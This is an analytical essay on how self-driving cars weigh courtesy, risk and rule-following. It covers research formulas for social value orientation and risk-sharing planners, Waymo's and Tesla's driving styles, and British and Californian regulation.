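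Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, define courtesy without measuring inconvenience at all. Their program estimates how likely the other driver is to take each possible action, first as if the car were absent and then with the car present. The courtesy reward depends on how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

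courtesy reward = exp(−D(behaviour without the car ‖ behaviour with the car))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The reward is 1 if the car leaves the other driver's plans unchanged and falls towards 0 as it disrupts them more. In simulated roundabouts, a car rewarded only for courtesy kept an average of 10.3 metres from the other car, compared with 8.7 metres for a selfish one, and the encounters were slightly shorter. The definition still relies on a baseline, which is what the driver would plan if the car were absent, and it treats a change the driver welcomes the same as one they resent.

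Wang and colleagues then estimated the motives of real drivers in 219 encounters at three roundabouts. They distinguished selfishness, courtesy and "confidence", a preference for making the other driver's behaviour predictable. Courtesy was the dominant motive 49% of the time among drivers entering an American roundabout with stop signs, 31% at an American one with yield signs, and 14% at a German one with yield signs.

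The researchers attribute the first difference to traffic rules and the second to culture. The first explanation is plausible, but it exposes a weakness in the measure, since a driver who stops because the law requires it appears courteous. The evidence for a cultural difference is thin, because it comes from 25 encounters at one American roundabout and 26 at one German roundabout, and two roundabouts can differ in many ways besides their country.

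### Courtesy as an angle

Psychologists study how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else. Their measure, *social value orientation* (SVO), expresses the balance as an angle φ:

g = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

The agent tries to maximise g. At an angle of 0° only its own reward counts, at 45° its own and the other's count equally, and at 90° only the other's counts. An agent with a negative angle is competitive and gains from the other's losses.

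Suppose that yielding lowers a car's reward by 2 and raises another driver's by 6. The car yields if −2 cos(φ) + 6 sin(φ) is above zero, which means that tan(φ) must be above one third, or φ above about 18 degrees.

The tangent of the angle is the weight on the other's reward when the car's own reward has a weight of 1, so choosing an angle amounts to choosing a weight and is just as hard. The scale can also mislead, because equal steps in the angle are not equal steps in the weight. Going from 0° to 45° raises the weight from 0 to 1, while going from 45° to 80° raises it to 5.7. In *Learn2Drive*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) use SVO in a cruise control system. They note that two weights adding up to 1 would also work, but prefer sines and cosines because the weights stay bounded and the angle keeps its usual meaning in psychology. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), which applies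 SVO to traffic bottlenecks, allows angles above 90°, at which a vehicle gives its own delay a negative weight.

Unlike the courtesy term of Sun and colleagues, the SVO formula has no baseline and no max(0, …), so a car with a positive angle gets credit for every benefit it brings to the other driver, including help nobody would have expected.

*Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) uses SVO mainly to predict what people will do. The program predicts a driver's path for each of many possible SVO angles, assuming that each driver chooses the best response to the others. It then compares these predictions with the driver's movements so far and selects the angle that fits best. The researchers tested this on 92 recorded merges onto a Californian motorway.

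| Prediction model | Error relative to the first model |
|---|---|
| Drivers treat one another as obstacles that stay in lane | 1.0 |
| Drivers respond to one another, and all are selfish | 0.947 |
| The same, with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| The same, with the angle updated during the merge | 0.753 |

Schwarting and colleagues report a 25% improvement from the first row to the last. About 5 percentage points of it come from letting drivers respond to one another, before SVO enters the model. The other 19 come from SVO, with 13 from the fixed angle and 7 from updating it (these sum to 20 because of rounding). Compared with the selfish model in the second row, SVO reduces the error by about a fifth.

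That is a substantial gain, but some of it could come simply from having a number to adjust for each driver. The table doesn't include a model with an equally flexible number unrelated to altruism, such as the driver's preferred following distance.

The estimated angles also change quickly. In one merge, the driver already in the lane appeared selfish after two seconds. After five seconds the driver dropped back to let the other car in and appeared much more generous, then closed the gap and appeared selfish again. *SocialTraj* (2025), a later prediction system, assumes instead that a driver's SVO stays the same during a short encounter. If the angle can reverse within seconds, it probably describes the manoeuvre more than the person. A driver who drops back out of kindness looks the same from above as one who does so out of caution.

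This hardly matters for prediction, but it matters more when a designer has to choose the car's own angle. Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them, and they suggest that a self-driving car could also become more competitive when merging. They also mention letting the user choose the angle, or giving the car a generous one. Their data don't show which of these options is right.

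Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SocialDriveGen*, object that one angle mixes up different motives. A selfish driver cares a great deal about their own safety and little about anyone else's, while a reckless driver cares little about either. An angle records only the proportion between the two concerns, so it cannot show that both are weak. Their other objection is that a driver cannot see where other people are trying to go, and so cannot realistically weigh their whole reward. Tian and colleagues therefore apply the angle only to safety, comfort and orderly driving, and add the driver's own goal separately:

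reward = m × (cos(φ) × own safety and comfort + sin(φ) × other's safety and comfort) + progress towards own goal

A reckless driver has a small m and can have any angle. In simulated traffic, lowering m from 1 to 0.3 raised the average score for reaching the goal from 0.37 to 0.69. Changing the angle from 0° to 45° raised it only to 0.48, and reduced the share of close encounters from 67% to 64%. The two numbers therefore have different effects in the simulator. Tian and colleagues built the simulator to produce varied test traffic, and did not check whether real drivers differ in these two ways.

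### Norms measured in a crossing game

A weight or an angle describes one driver, but a smooth encounter depends on both drivers. Two very considerate drivers can each wait for the other to go. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how encounters that go well differ from those that go badly. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, they recorded 3,456 encounters between 96 people playing a computer game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on straight paths that crossed. The players could only speed up or slow down, and a typical game lasted about six seconds.

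Each player started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent changing speed. The first to cross gained 50. In a collision, the vehicle's score became −100 and the pedestrian's −150.

Yang and colleagues sorted the games by the two players' combined score and identified three principles behind the best ones. The first, *outcome predictability*, means that it becomes clear early who will cross first. They measured it with a program that estimates the chances of each outcome from the players' movements. The second, *value alignment*, means that one player presses on while the other yields, so their SVO angles add up to about 90°. The third, *advantage awareness*, means that priority goes to the player with the better starting position, the higher speed or the smaller penalty for a collision.

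The researchers wrote these principles into the instructions for a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Because the model was too slow to play in real time, they trained a small network to copy its decisions, and 24 new participants played against the network without knowing it was a program. Together, the two players scored nearly four times as much as when the network was copied from the same model without the principles, and 43% more than when two people played each other. The human partners also did best against the network trained with the principles.

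The scoring rule explains much of this. A pair earns 50 to 150 points together if it avoids a collision and −250 if it doesn't. One collision in every ten games therefore lowers the average by 30 to 40 points, so the combined score largely reflects how rarely the players collide. The three principles raised that score only 12% above what the researchers got by merely instructing the model to fear collisions more than it valued crossing first. Courtesy concerns the encounters that don't end in a crash, which on real roads are nearly all of them.

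Yang and colleagues conclude more broadly that neither imitating people nor optimising task rewards is enough to recover social norms. To test imitation, they trained four networks to copy human decisions, and none did as well as the network with the principles. The one trained only on the best games did worse than the other three, perhaps because its training data included no recoveries from a bad start. But these networks played only against other programs. The three principles came from the same recordings, so the recordings did contain the information, and the experiment shows that one simple way of copying people failed to extract it.

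A supplementary experiment further weakens the case against rewards. The researchers trained two agents by reinforcement learning. The first agent's reward was based on its own score. The second agent's reward also had terms for the players' combined score, for predictability and for angles that add up to 90°. The second agent ranked first of ten programs in both its own score and the combined score. Norms can therefore work well as terms in a reward, once somebody has thought of them. The selfish reward failed, as Sun and colleagues would have expected.

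Even the benefit of the norms is uncertain in this comparison, because the second agent also had twice the weight on collision probability. No agent had the combined-score term without the other two, and an agent with only that term added might have done nearly as well.

The game also limits what readers can learn about courtesy from the principles. The researchers defined a "good" encounter as one with a high combined score, so a different scoring rule might have produced different principles. They calculated the SVO angles from the players' progress and speed, so a player who slowed down counted as more altruistic whatever the reason. They left out competitive angles because, they argued, nobody could gain from another player's loss. But they paid participants according to their final ranking, which gave everyone some reason to want the others to score less.

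Advantage awareness would be the hardest principle to apply on a street. Because the pedestrian loses more in a collision, the vehicle was instructed to be more assertive and the pedestrian to yield. The human players had behaved similarly, with the vehicle more likely to cross first even when neither side had a head start. This makes sense within the game, since any shared rule about who goes first prevents collisions. On a street, the principle would let a car keep going because the pedestrian has more to lose. Someone who thinks the pedestrian's greater danger is a reason for the car to wait would want the opposite rule, which could prevent collisions just as well if everyone followed it.

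## Who sets the driving style of cars on the road

Sun and colleagues could leave the courtesy weight unsettled because their cars drove only in simulations, but a company that puts cars in city traffic has to decide how courteous they will be. Even if its software contains nothing like a courtesy weight, each car will push into some gaps and wait for others, and somebody has approved that behaviour. Waymo decides this itself, Tesla leaves part of the decision to the driver, and legislators in Britain and California have begun to set limits.

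### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi subsidiary, spent years running cars that deferred to nearly everyone. It then set out to make them "confidently assertive", Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Chris Ludwick, a Waymo senior director of product management, told Bindley that overly passive cars become disruptive and that the company needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

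According to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), passengers and other road users had also complained about the old style, saying that the cars hesitated too long when merging or stood for minutes behind badly parked vehicles.

Ludwick's reason has some force, because a car can be too polite even if only other people's time counts. Suppose a car stops to let another driver in, which saves that driver 5 seconds but delays each of the four drivers queuing behind by 5 seconds. A courtesy term that counts only the driver let in would reward the stop, although it delays the others by 20 seconds in total. The argument is weaker at a crosswalk, where pulling away close behind a pedestrian may save the queue a second or two but can frighten the pedestrian.

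Waymo has also argued that assertive cars are easier to predict. In June 2025 SFist summarised a San Francisco Chronicle report describing cars that began rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. David Margines, another product director at Waymo, told the Chronicle that an assertive driver does what other people expect. That is plausible for merging, where a hesitant car is hard to predict, but a car that always gives way is predictable too. In an interview for WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, Bindley recalled that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other driver go.

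People's reactions depended partly on where they were. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo had caught him off guard by starting to accelerate as soon as he was past its front. A driver saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so, and compared them to aggressive New York taxis. A regular passenger who had avoided taking Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough now found them as good as an Uber driver, though they sometimes passed other cars uncomfortably closely. Another resident disliked being stuck behind a Waymo that made a full stop on an empty street, but didn't entirely trust the cars to judge when it was safe not to stop fully.

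Ludwick said that Waymo designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, but that the rules can conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, so a car behind a stopped delivery truck has to break one of the rules. Waymo's cars now cross the line, as Ludwick says a human would. This choice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the rules alone. Somebody decided that obstructing traffic is worse here, and somebody must also decide how long the car should wait before crossing.

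Bindley also describes an illegal U-turn in San Bruno and a Waymo that killed a well-known neighbourhood cat. Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents of rule-breaking, and the article does not show that the new style caused either event. In the WUKY interview, Bindley said the cars were not meant to bend rules.

### Crash figures beside the complaints

Waymo's safety record is good. When Bindley's article appeared, the company reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers. In a newer analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The earlier figure counted only serious injuries, so the lower percentage is not evidence of a decline.

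Earlier data come mostly from before the change of style. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million miles driven until January 2025. The research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Nearly four fifths of the miles in the newer analysis were driven after that date, so the cars remained much safer than human drivers while many of them drove more assertively. This does not show whether they would have crashed even less in the old style. Margines said that Waymo's data showed the human-like behaviours had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

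None of these figures measures courtesy. When a car pushes into a queue and everyone else brakes in time, the crash count stays the same. In June 2026, a Los Angeles Times columnist described riding in a Waymo that edged into bumper-to-bumper traffic in Venice Beach to turn left, while other drivers gave it nasty looks. The columnist thought the manoeuvre was rude, but "not my fault". The same column cites a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Both observations can be true, and a designer could improve a car's safety without improving its courtesy, or the reverse.

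### Tesla's menu of speed profiles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, so a driver has to watch the road and take over if necessary. The driver can also choose a speed profile, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which Tesla introduced in October 2025. Shepardson (2025) reported in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode* that Tesla reposted a message that praised the way the new mode weaves through traffic and added, "If you are running late, this is the mode for you."

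A driver who is running late benefits from choosing a pushy driving profile, but much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose the profile saves its user 6 seconds at each merge and harms the driver behind as much as an 8-second delay would. Any customer who thinks only of their own journey will choose it, whatever everyone else does. But if all drivers choose it, and each is cut off as often as they cut in, they all end up the equivalent of 2 seconds worse off per merge. Pedestrians and cyclists are in a weaker position, since they have no profile to choose.

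Tesla decides which driving styles are on the menu, and a cautious person can pick a named option and be driven in a way they would never have dared to drive themselves. Human drivers have always been free to drive impatiently, though, so it is partly right to say that the menu lets owners pass on their own habits, especially while the owner remains legally responsible.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information after social media users reported that cars in this mode could exceed speed limits. It said the human driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month it had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas, based on 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those figures cover Full Self-Driving as a whole, and Shepardson does not link any of the crashes to a particular profile.

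A regulator can also get a driving option removed. In 2022 Tesla recalled cars with an earlier version of the software because it let them roll through stop signs. The OECD's *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* collects press reports that the new mode also rolls through stop signs, but its summaries are machine-written, so they are better treated as leads than as proof.

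NHTSA's more recent steps concern other problems. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the agency has escalated a separate investigation into how the system performs in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. The agency opened its review, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, on 9 October 2026 and must decide whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, NHTSA will need a different answer from the one it gave about Mad Max, because a robotaxi's passenger is not driving.

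### What outsiders can see

Neither company has published the reward or cost function that its cars use on public roads. Waymo has offered a description, a few examples and a large amount of crash data. Nobody can tell from these whether its engineers raised the value of passengers' time, lowered the penalty for making others brake, changed the training data or wrote special rules for crosswalks. These changes might produce the same behaviour at one junction and quite different behaviour at the next. For Tesla, the public has the names of the profiles and drivers' reports about them. The investigation into poor visibility reveals little, because nearly all of the 55 documents Land Line found on NHTSA's page for it were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

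Publishing a few of the weights might help less than expected, because a weight means little without the rest of the formula, as Sun and colleagues' fit to real lane changes showed. A more useful figure would be how many times per thousand miles a company's cars make other drivers brake hard, reported for each city and before and after each change of driving style. This figure would reveal no trade secrets about the software, and a regulator could set a limit on it.

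### The careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, human drivers are careless if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. They are inconsiderate only if they inconvenience someone. The second test resembles the courtesy term and raises the same baseline problem, because a court still has to decide what the other person was entitled to expect.

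Parliament has extended the first test to self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires them to be able to travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act sets no numerical threshold for either. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government cannot authorise any self-driving vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

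The Department for Transport has so far published only a draft, which came out in June 2026 and contains ten principles. In October, the trade association techUK explained in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department would analyse the responses and Parliament would then have to approve the final version. In the meantime, companies can apply to run cars without a safety driver under the scheme described in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Londoners have been able to book AI-driven taxis since 3 September 2026, but these still have a safety driver, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

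Some people asked the department for a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. An engineer could have used the indifference formula to convert that into a crash penalty. The department declined, mainly because British deployments will be too small for some time to give statistically significant results, and because collision statistics only become available after a vehicle is on the road. It also pointed out that crash rates vary between types of road and that some local police data are unreliable. These are good reasons not to rely on a number at authorisation but weaker reasons for never having one, and the government will have to report on the fleet's safety every year anyway.

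The draft relies instead on behaviour that examiners can observe, such as anticipating hazards and driving predictably. Members of the public who attended workshops for the department also described careful and competent driving in terms of behaviour, though they often found the phrase ambiguous. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the British driving test, has helped adapt the examiners' framework for self-driving vehicles. Under the DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking*, an examiner grades a human candidate's misjudgement partly by its effect on others:

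| Effect on an approaching vehicle | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down, with no loss of safety | Driving fault | The candidate fails at the sixteenth |
| It has to brake heavily | Serious fault | Immediate failure |
| The examiner has to act to avoid a collision | Dangerous fault | Immediate failure |

This is a little like a cost function in which making one driver brake heavily counts as much as making sixteen slow down gently, except that the examiner does not subtract the time the candidate saved, so no amount of progress makes up for a serious fault. Short of a serious fault, candidates have a lot of freedom. A candidate could make fifteen drivers slow down and still pass, unless the examiner decided that repeating the fault made it serious. Examiners may not penalise experienced drivers for safely taking gaps that a learner would leave.

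The British standard of a "careful and competent" driver is much easier to turn into a pass/fail test than into a weight in a reward function. Two careful and competent drivers can pull into different-sized gaps in traffic at the same junction, and both would pass. A company could make its cars noticeably pushier within that range without breaking any rule, and the standard would give it no reason to prefer one setting to another.

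The draft comes closest to courtesy in its seventh principle, under which vehicles should be "considerate" around pedestrians, cyclists and others at greater risk. Clinch and Chamberlayne report in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that their law firm objected to this wording because it seems weaker than the careful and competent standard. A respondent to an earlier consultation had the opposite worry, that very cautious cars might provoke human drivers into driving aggressively. The word "considerate" cannot settle that disagreement until examiners agree on which manoeuvres fail the test. The sixth principle raises the problem of how to divide the risk of injury between people.

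### Tickets and a freeway ban in California

The police who stopped the Waymo in San Bruno could not ticket it because California had no way to cite a car without a driver. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved new rules in April 2026 (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Since 1 July, police have been able to give the operating company a "notice of noncompliance" when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

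An engineer would do better to count violations than to treat such notices as a price. Suppose, for illustration, that each notice costs the company 100 dollars and that the police catch one violation in a thousand. The average violation then costs 10 cents. If an illegal turn saves 20 seconds, and the company values its passenger's time at one cent a second, the turn is worth 20 cents, so by this calculation the car should make it. Waymo can instead check its own recordings for illegal turns, whether or not a police officer was watching, and a regulator could demand that the rate stay below a limit, much like the "acceptably low risk" in the British Act.

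In November 2026 California went further and barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes cars that handled closed lanes and construction zones badly, and one that tried to drive past a rolling road block, in which highway patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide and issued a recall, which also covered junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Hogan attributes the problem to situations the software could not interpret, and doesn't connect the road block incident to overly assertive driving, though it could be read that way.

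The ban prohibits the behaviour outright rather than giving it a weight, and compliance would be fairly easy to test, since Waymo could stage a road block on a closed track and see whether the car stays behind the patrol cars. Almost nobody thinks the car should overtake them, so the behaviour is hard to program but not contested. The manoeuvres that divided people in San Francisco are harder for the state to regulate. A police officer who sees a car ignore a no-U-turn sign can now issue a notice, but if the same car edges into a queue and four drivers ease off to let it in, there may be no violation to record.

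## Moral trade-offs as terms in the reward

A car that edges into a queue slightly delays the drivers who let it in. Other manoeuvres shift risk from one person to another, so whoever writes the car's reward function has to decide how much weight to give each person's safety.

Public debate about moral trade-offs in self-driving cars has focused on crashes where someone is certain to die. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues ask whether a car should swerve into one jaywalking teenager to save its three elderly passengers. They add that cars will more often have to divide a risk of harm between people when no one is certain to be harmed.

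A self-driving car makes an ordinary moral trade-off when it overtakes a cyclist. Moving half a metre further out gives the cyclist more room but puts the passenger closer to oncoming traffic. Staying behind is safer for both but delays the passenger. Nearly every such encounter ends without injury whatever the car does, so nobody notices that it made a choice.

Engineers often define *risk* as the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, which is scored from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst injury). A collision with a probability of 10 in a million and a severity of 0.5 therefore has a risk of 5 per million, the same as a collision that is half as likely and twice as severe.

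### Three ways to share a risk

Suppose a car can overtake the cyclist in two ways. In option A it passes close by, and in option B it moves well out. The risks are invented and given per million trips.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 1 | 3.5 |
| Cyclist's risk | 5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 6 | 7 |
| Highest individual risk | 5 | 3.5 |
| Difference between the two | 4 | 0 |

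A car that minimises the total takes A, which does the least harm overall. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the passenger or the cyclist would also face a lower average risk under A (3) than under B (3.5).

A car that protects the worst-off person takes B. The cyclist can complain that A exposes them to five times the passenger's risk, and nobody has as strong a complaint about B. But this principle depends only on the highest risk, so a car following it would raise the passenger's risk from 1 to 4.8 just to lower the cyclist's from 5 to 4.9.

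A car that equalises the risks also takes B. But a third option that gave both people a risk of 10 would be as equal as B, and almost nobody would want it. Equality therefore makes sense only in combination with another principle.

Moving over lowered the total risk in the earlier cyclist example but raises it here. People who agree that the passenger and the cyclist matter equally can still disagree about what the car should do.

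### A planner that combines the principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that uses all three principles, plus responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk. At each step, the planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each poses to every road user, and follows the one with the lowest cost.

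The collision probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The severity comes from a formula, fitted to American crash records, that uses speed, mass, collision angle and the part of the vehicle hit. When a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, for example, the cyclist undergoes 94% of the combined change in speed. The researchers deliberately left out age and gender. They also wanted to avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong injury, but they made a judgement anyway by measuring the probability of a serious injury or worse, which treats the two as equal.

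The part of the cost that concerns risk is another weighted sum:

risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × average difference in risk + w_M × (greatest possible harm)^γ − w_B × responsibility discount

With only the first two terms, the penalty is 3w_B + 4w_E for option A and 3.5w_B for option B, so the car takes A only if w_B is more than eight times w_E.

The third term is meant to protect the worst-off, but it depends only on how bad a collision would be, not how likely it is. If the car would hit the cyclist equally hard under both options, the term has the same value for the cyclist under both. It could even favour A, if the worst possible crash is a head-on collision that can happen only under B.

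The responsibility discount gives less weight to the risk to people who cause the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. It also slightly discounts the risk to motorised road users, however well they behave, because their vehicles endanger others. In the example, a 40% discount on the passenger's risk would make both totals 5.6 and remove the argument for A. A discount on the cyclist's risk would strengthen that argument. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a planner has too little information to judge responsibility well. For example, it may be unable to tell whether a pedestrian who runs into the road is careless or fleeing danger.

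The planner also rejects any path above the maximum acceptable risk if there is an acceptable alternative, such as staying behind the cyclist. If no path is acceptable, it chooses one based only on risk, without weighing comfort or travel time.

The researchers tested the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. The 100 highest risks to the car were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the 100 highest risks to other people were lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The simulated crashes gave weaker evidence, because there were few of them and the harm to other road users as a whole was about the same under both planners.

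The other road users in the simulation did not react to the car, so Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of the test. They also did not test a planner that minimised only the total risk. The results suggest that counting other people's risk helps, but they don't show what the principles of equality and protecting the worst-off add.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, report that the planner started a debate. They write that Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, objected that some of its principles were taken out of context and can directly oppose each other. The principles do conflict in the overtaking example, where the weights determine the outcome. Geisslinger and colleagues left the choice of weights open. They hoped that road users would agree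 on them, but allowed that countries or even individuals might want different ones.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. It may correctly calculate that the car can safely cut in from another driver's blind spot, but that driver doesn't know the manoeuvre is safe. Their own planner also estimates how well other drivers can predict the car's movements. In one simulated merge, it took a narrow gap when they could predict them well and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't.

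They ran 683 scenarios with a planner that considered only the car's risk, one that considered only everyone else's, and one that added the two together. Compared with the first planner, the combined one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the average risk of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%. The purely altruistic planner had the highest total risk because it endangered its own car without making the others much safer. The results are encouraging for counting everyone's risk, but 547 of the scenarios were versions of one invented T-junction, and here too the other vehicles did not react to the car.

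### Whether crash dilemmas matter

A common objection to this subject is that a car will almost never have to choose whom to kill. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), a review of Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's book on such dilemmas, adds practical reasons to doubt their relevance. Current systems can't reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. They also can't predict what will happen if the car swerves, particularly if it leaves the road. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the review as a doctoral student, concludes that the car should brake by default.

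UN Regulation R157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, already comes close to this. According to Hölzer, it allows a car to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking, both for its occupants and for other road users, does not cause another collision, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than is manageable.

Awad and colleagues reply that the right answer to a dilemma does not depend on how often it occurs. They also doubt that anyone knows how often human drivers face one, since those who die can't report it and those who survive may not have realised they faced one. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that engineers should spend much time on dilemmas that may hardly ever happen.

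The everyday division of risk is a better reason to care. Suppose the risks in the overtaking example are of serious injury, and a company's cars make ten million such trips. Option A seriously injures about 10 passengers and 50 cyclists, while option B seriously injures about 35 of each. By choosing B, the company spares about 15 cyclists and injures about 25 more passengers, even though no single trip involved a choice between two victims.

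Any weighted reward that covers collisions involves a choice of this kind, even if the engineer who wrote it has never thought about dilemmas. For example, a reward that covers only harm to the car's occupants gives no weight to the cyclist's risk. Braking by default is sensible in an emergency, but it doesn't determine how fast the car should have been going beforehand or how close to the cyclist it should have been.

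*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) similarly points out that legality, efficiency and comfort conflict in routine driving. It proposes scoring each path by how well it fits the reasons of the people involved, with adjustable weights.

Hölzer's point about sensors still counts against the part of the debate about whether to save the young or the old, since a rule for that choice has little use in a car that can't tell them apart.

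### Rules in strict order

Some engineers prefer to avoid weights. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a system they used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A *rulebook* is a set of rules in order of priority, and each rule measures how badly a path violates it. The car compares two paths on the most important rule first and uses less important rules only to break ties. Human safety has the highest priority, and comfort and progress have the lowest.

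Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane and the car can avoid it only by crossing a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line, so the car crosses the line. No amount of comfort or saved time can make up for a worse violation of a higher rule. Designers can also add a new rule at the bottom of the ranking without changing any preference the rulebook already expresses, whereas a new term in a weighted sum can change all of them.

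The order can be as contentious as any weight. In one experiment, two oncoming vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one of them on the wrong side of the road, and the car could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane because this gave it more distance to slow down before hitting the vehicle there. When the designers ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse than all others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle on the wrong side at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues write that national or global regulations should settle such choices about safety and liability after a public debate, rather than leaving them to engineers.

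Putting human life first also doesn't settle whose life comes first. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring harm by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. If this is added up across everyone, the rule resembles minimising total harm, which favours option A. If the designers write separate rules for the passenger and the cyclist without ranking them, the rulebook can't be used to compare A with B, and the developers have to choose. If the passenger's rule comes first, the car takes A even if the cyclist's risk is 500 instead of 5.

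A strict order also causes a problem in ordinary driving. Suppose the top rule minimises the risk to human life and the next one rewards progress. Every trip carries some risk, even if only one in a billion, and a parked car creates almost none. Parking therefore always scores better on the first rule, so progress is never considered and the car never moves. Geisslinger and colleagues mention this as the "freezing robot problem". The original rulebooks avoided it by judging completed trips. A safe arrival and a day in the garage both injure nobody, so progress breaks the tie, but a safe arrival isn't yet certain when the car is planning a trip.

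Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, solves this by giving each rule a limit of acceptable risk. Only the excess counts as a violation:

violation = max(0, risk − acceptable risk)

If the limit is 4 per million for each person, option A exceeds it for the cyclist and option B exceeds it for nobody, so the car takes B. If the limit is 6, both options are acceptable, so the car follows the lower rules and takes whichever is faster, even if it saves only a tenth of a second. If the limit is 2, both options exceed it for someone, so the limit doesn't settle the dispute between the passenger and the cyclist.

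The limit therefore brings back the trade-off between safety and progress in another form. A weighted sum penalises every unit of risk equally, whereas a rulebook with limits doesn't penalise risk below the limit and lets no amount of progress make up for risk above it. A cyclist might reasonably object to a rise in risk from 3.5 to 5 that saves the passenger a tenth of a second.

Wongpiromsarn regards this as an advantage. Without a limit, the car would keep reducing a tiny risk and nothing else would affect its choices. A limit also lets engineers trace each choice to a particular rule, and lets a regulator write the basic rulebook. The law already limits risk in this way, since a speed limit sets how much danger to accept for the sake of getting somewhere. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends the method to merging onto a highway. Its rules cover collisions,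 braking by the car behind, following distance and comfort, so courtesy is a rule with its own limit instead of a weight.

This is a good argument that limits are easier to debate in public than weights. But somebody still has to choose the number and what it applies to. If the limit is one in a million for each manoeuvre, a car that makes 100 manoeuvres a day can expose people to a risk of one in 10,000 every day without exceeding the limit.

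### Germany's 2017 rules and later guidance

In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving published what Awad and colleagues call the first official guidelines for the ethical choices of automated vehicles. In their summary, Rule 7 gives human life priority over animal life in a dilemma, and Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age. Rule 9 does not clearly settle whether a car should sacrifice a few people to save many, but it leaves that possibility open.

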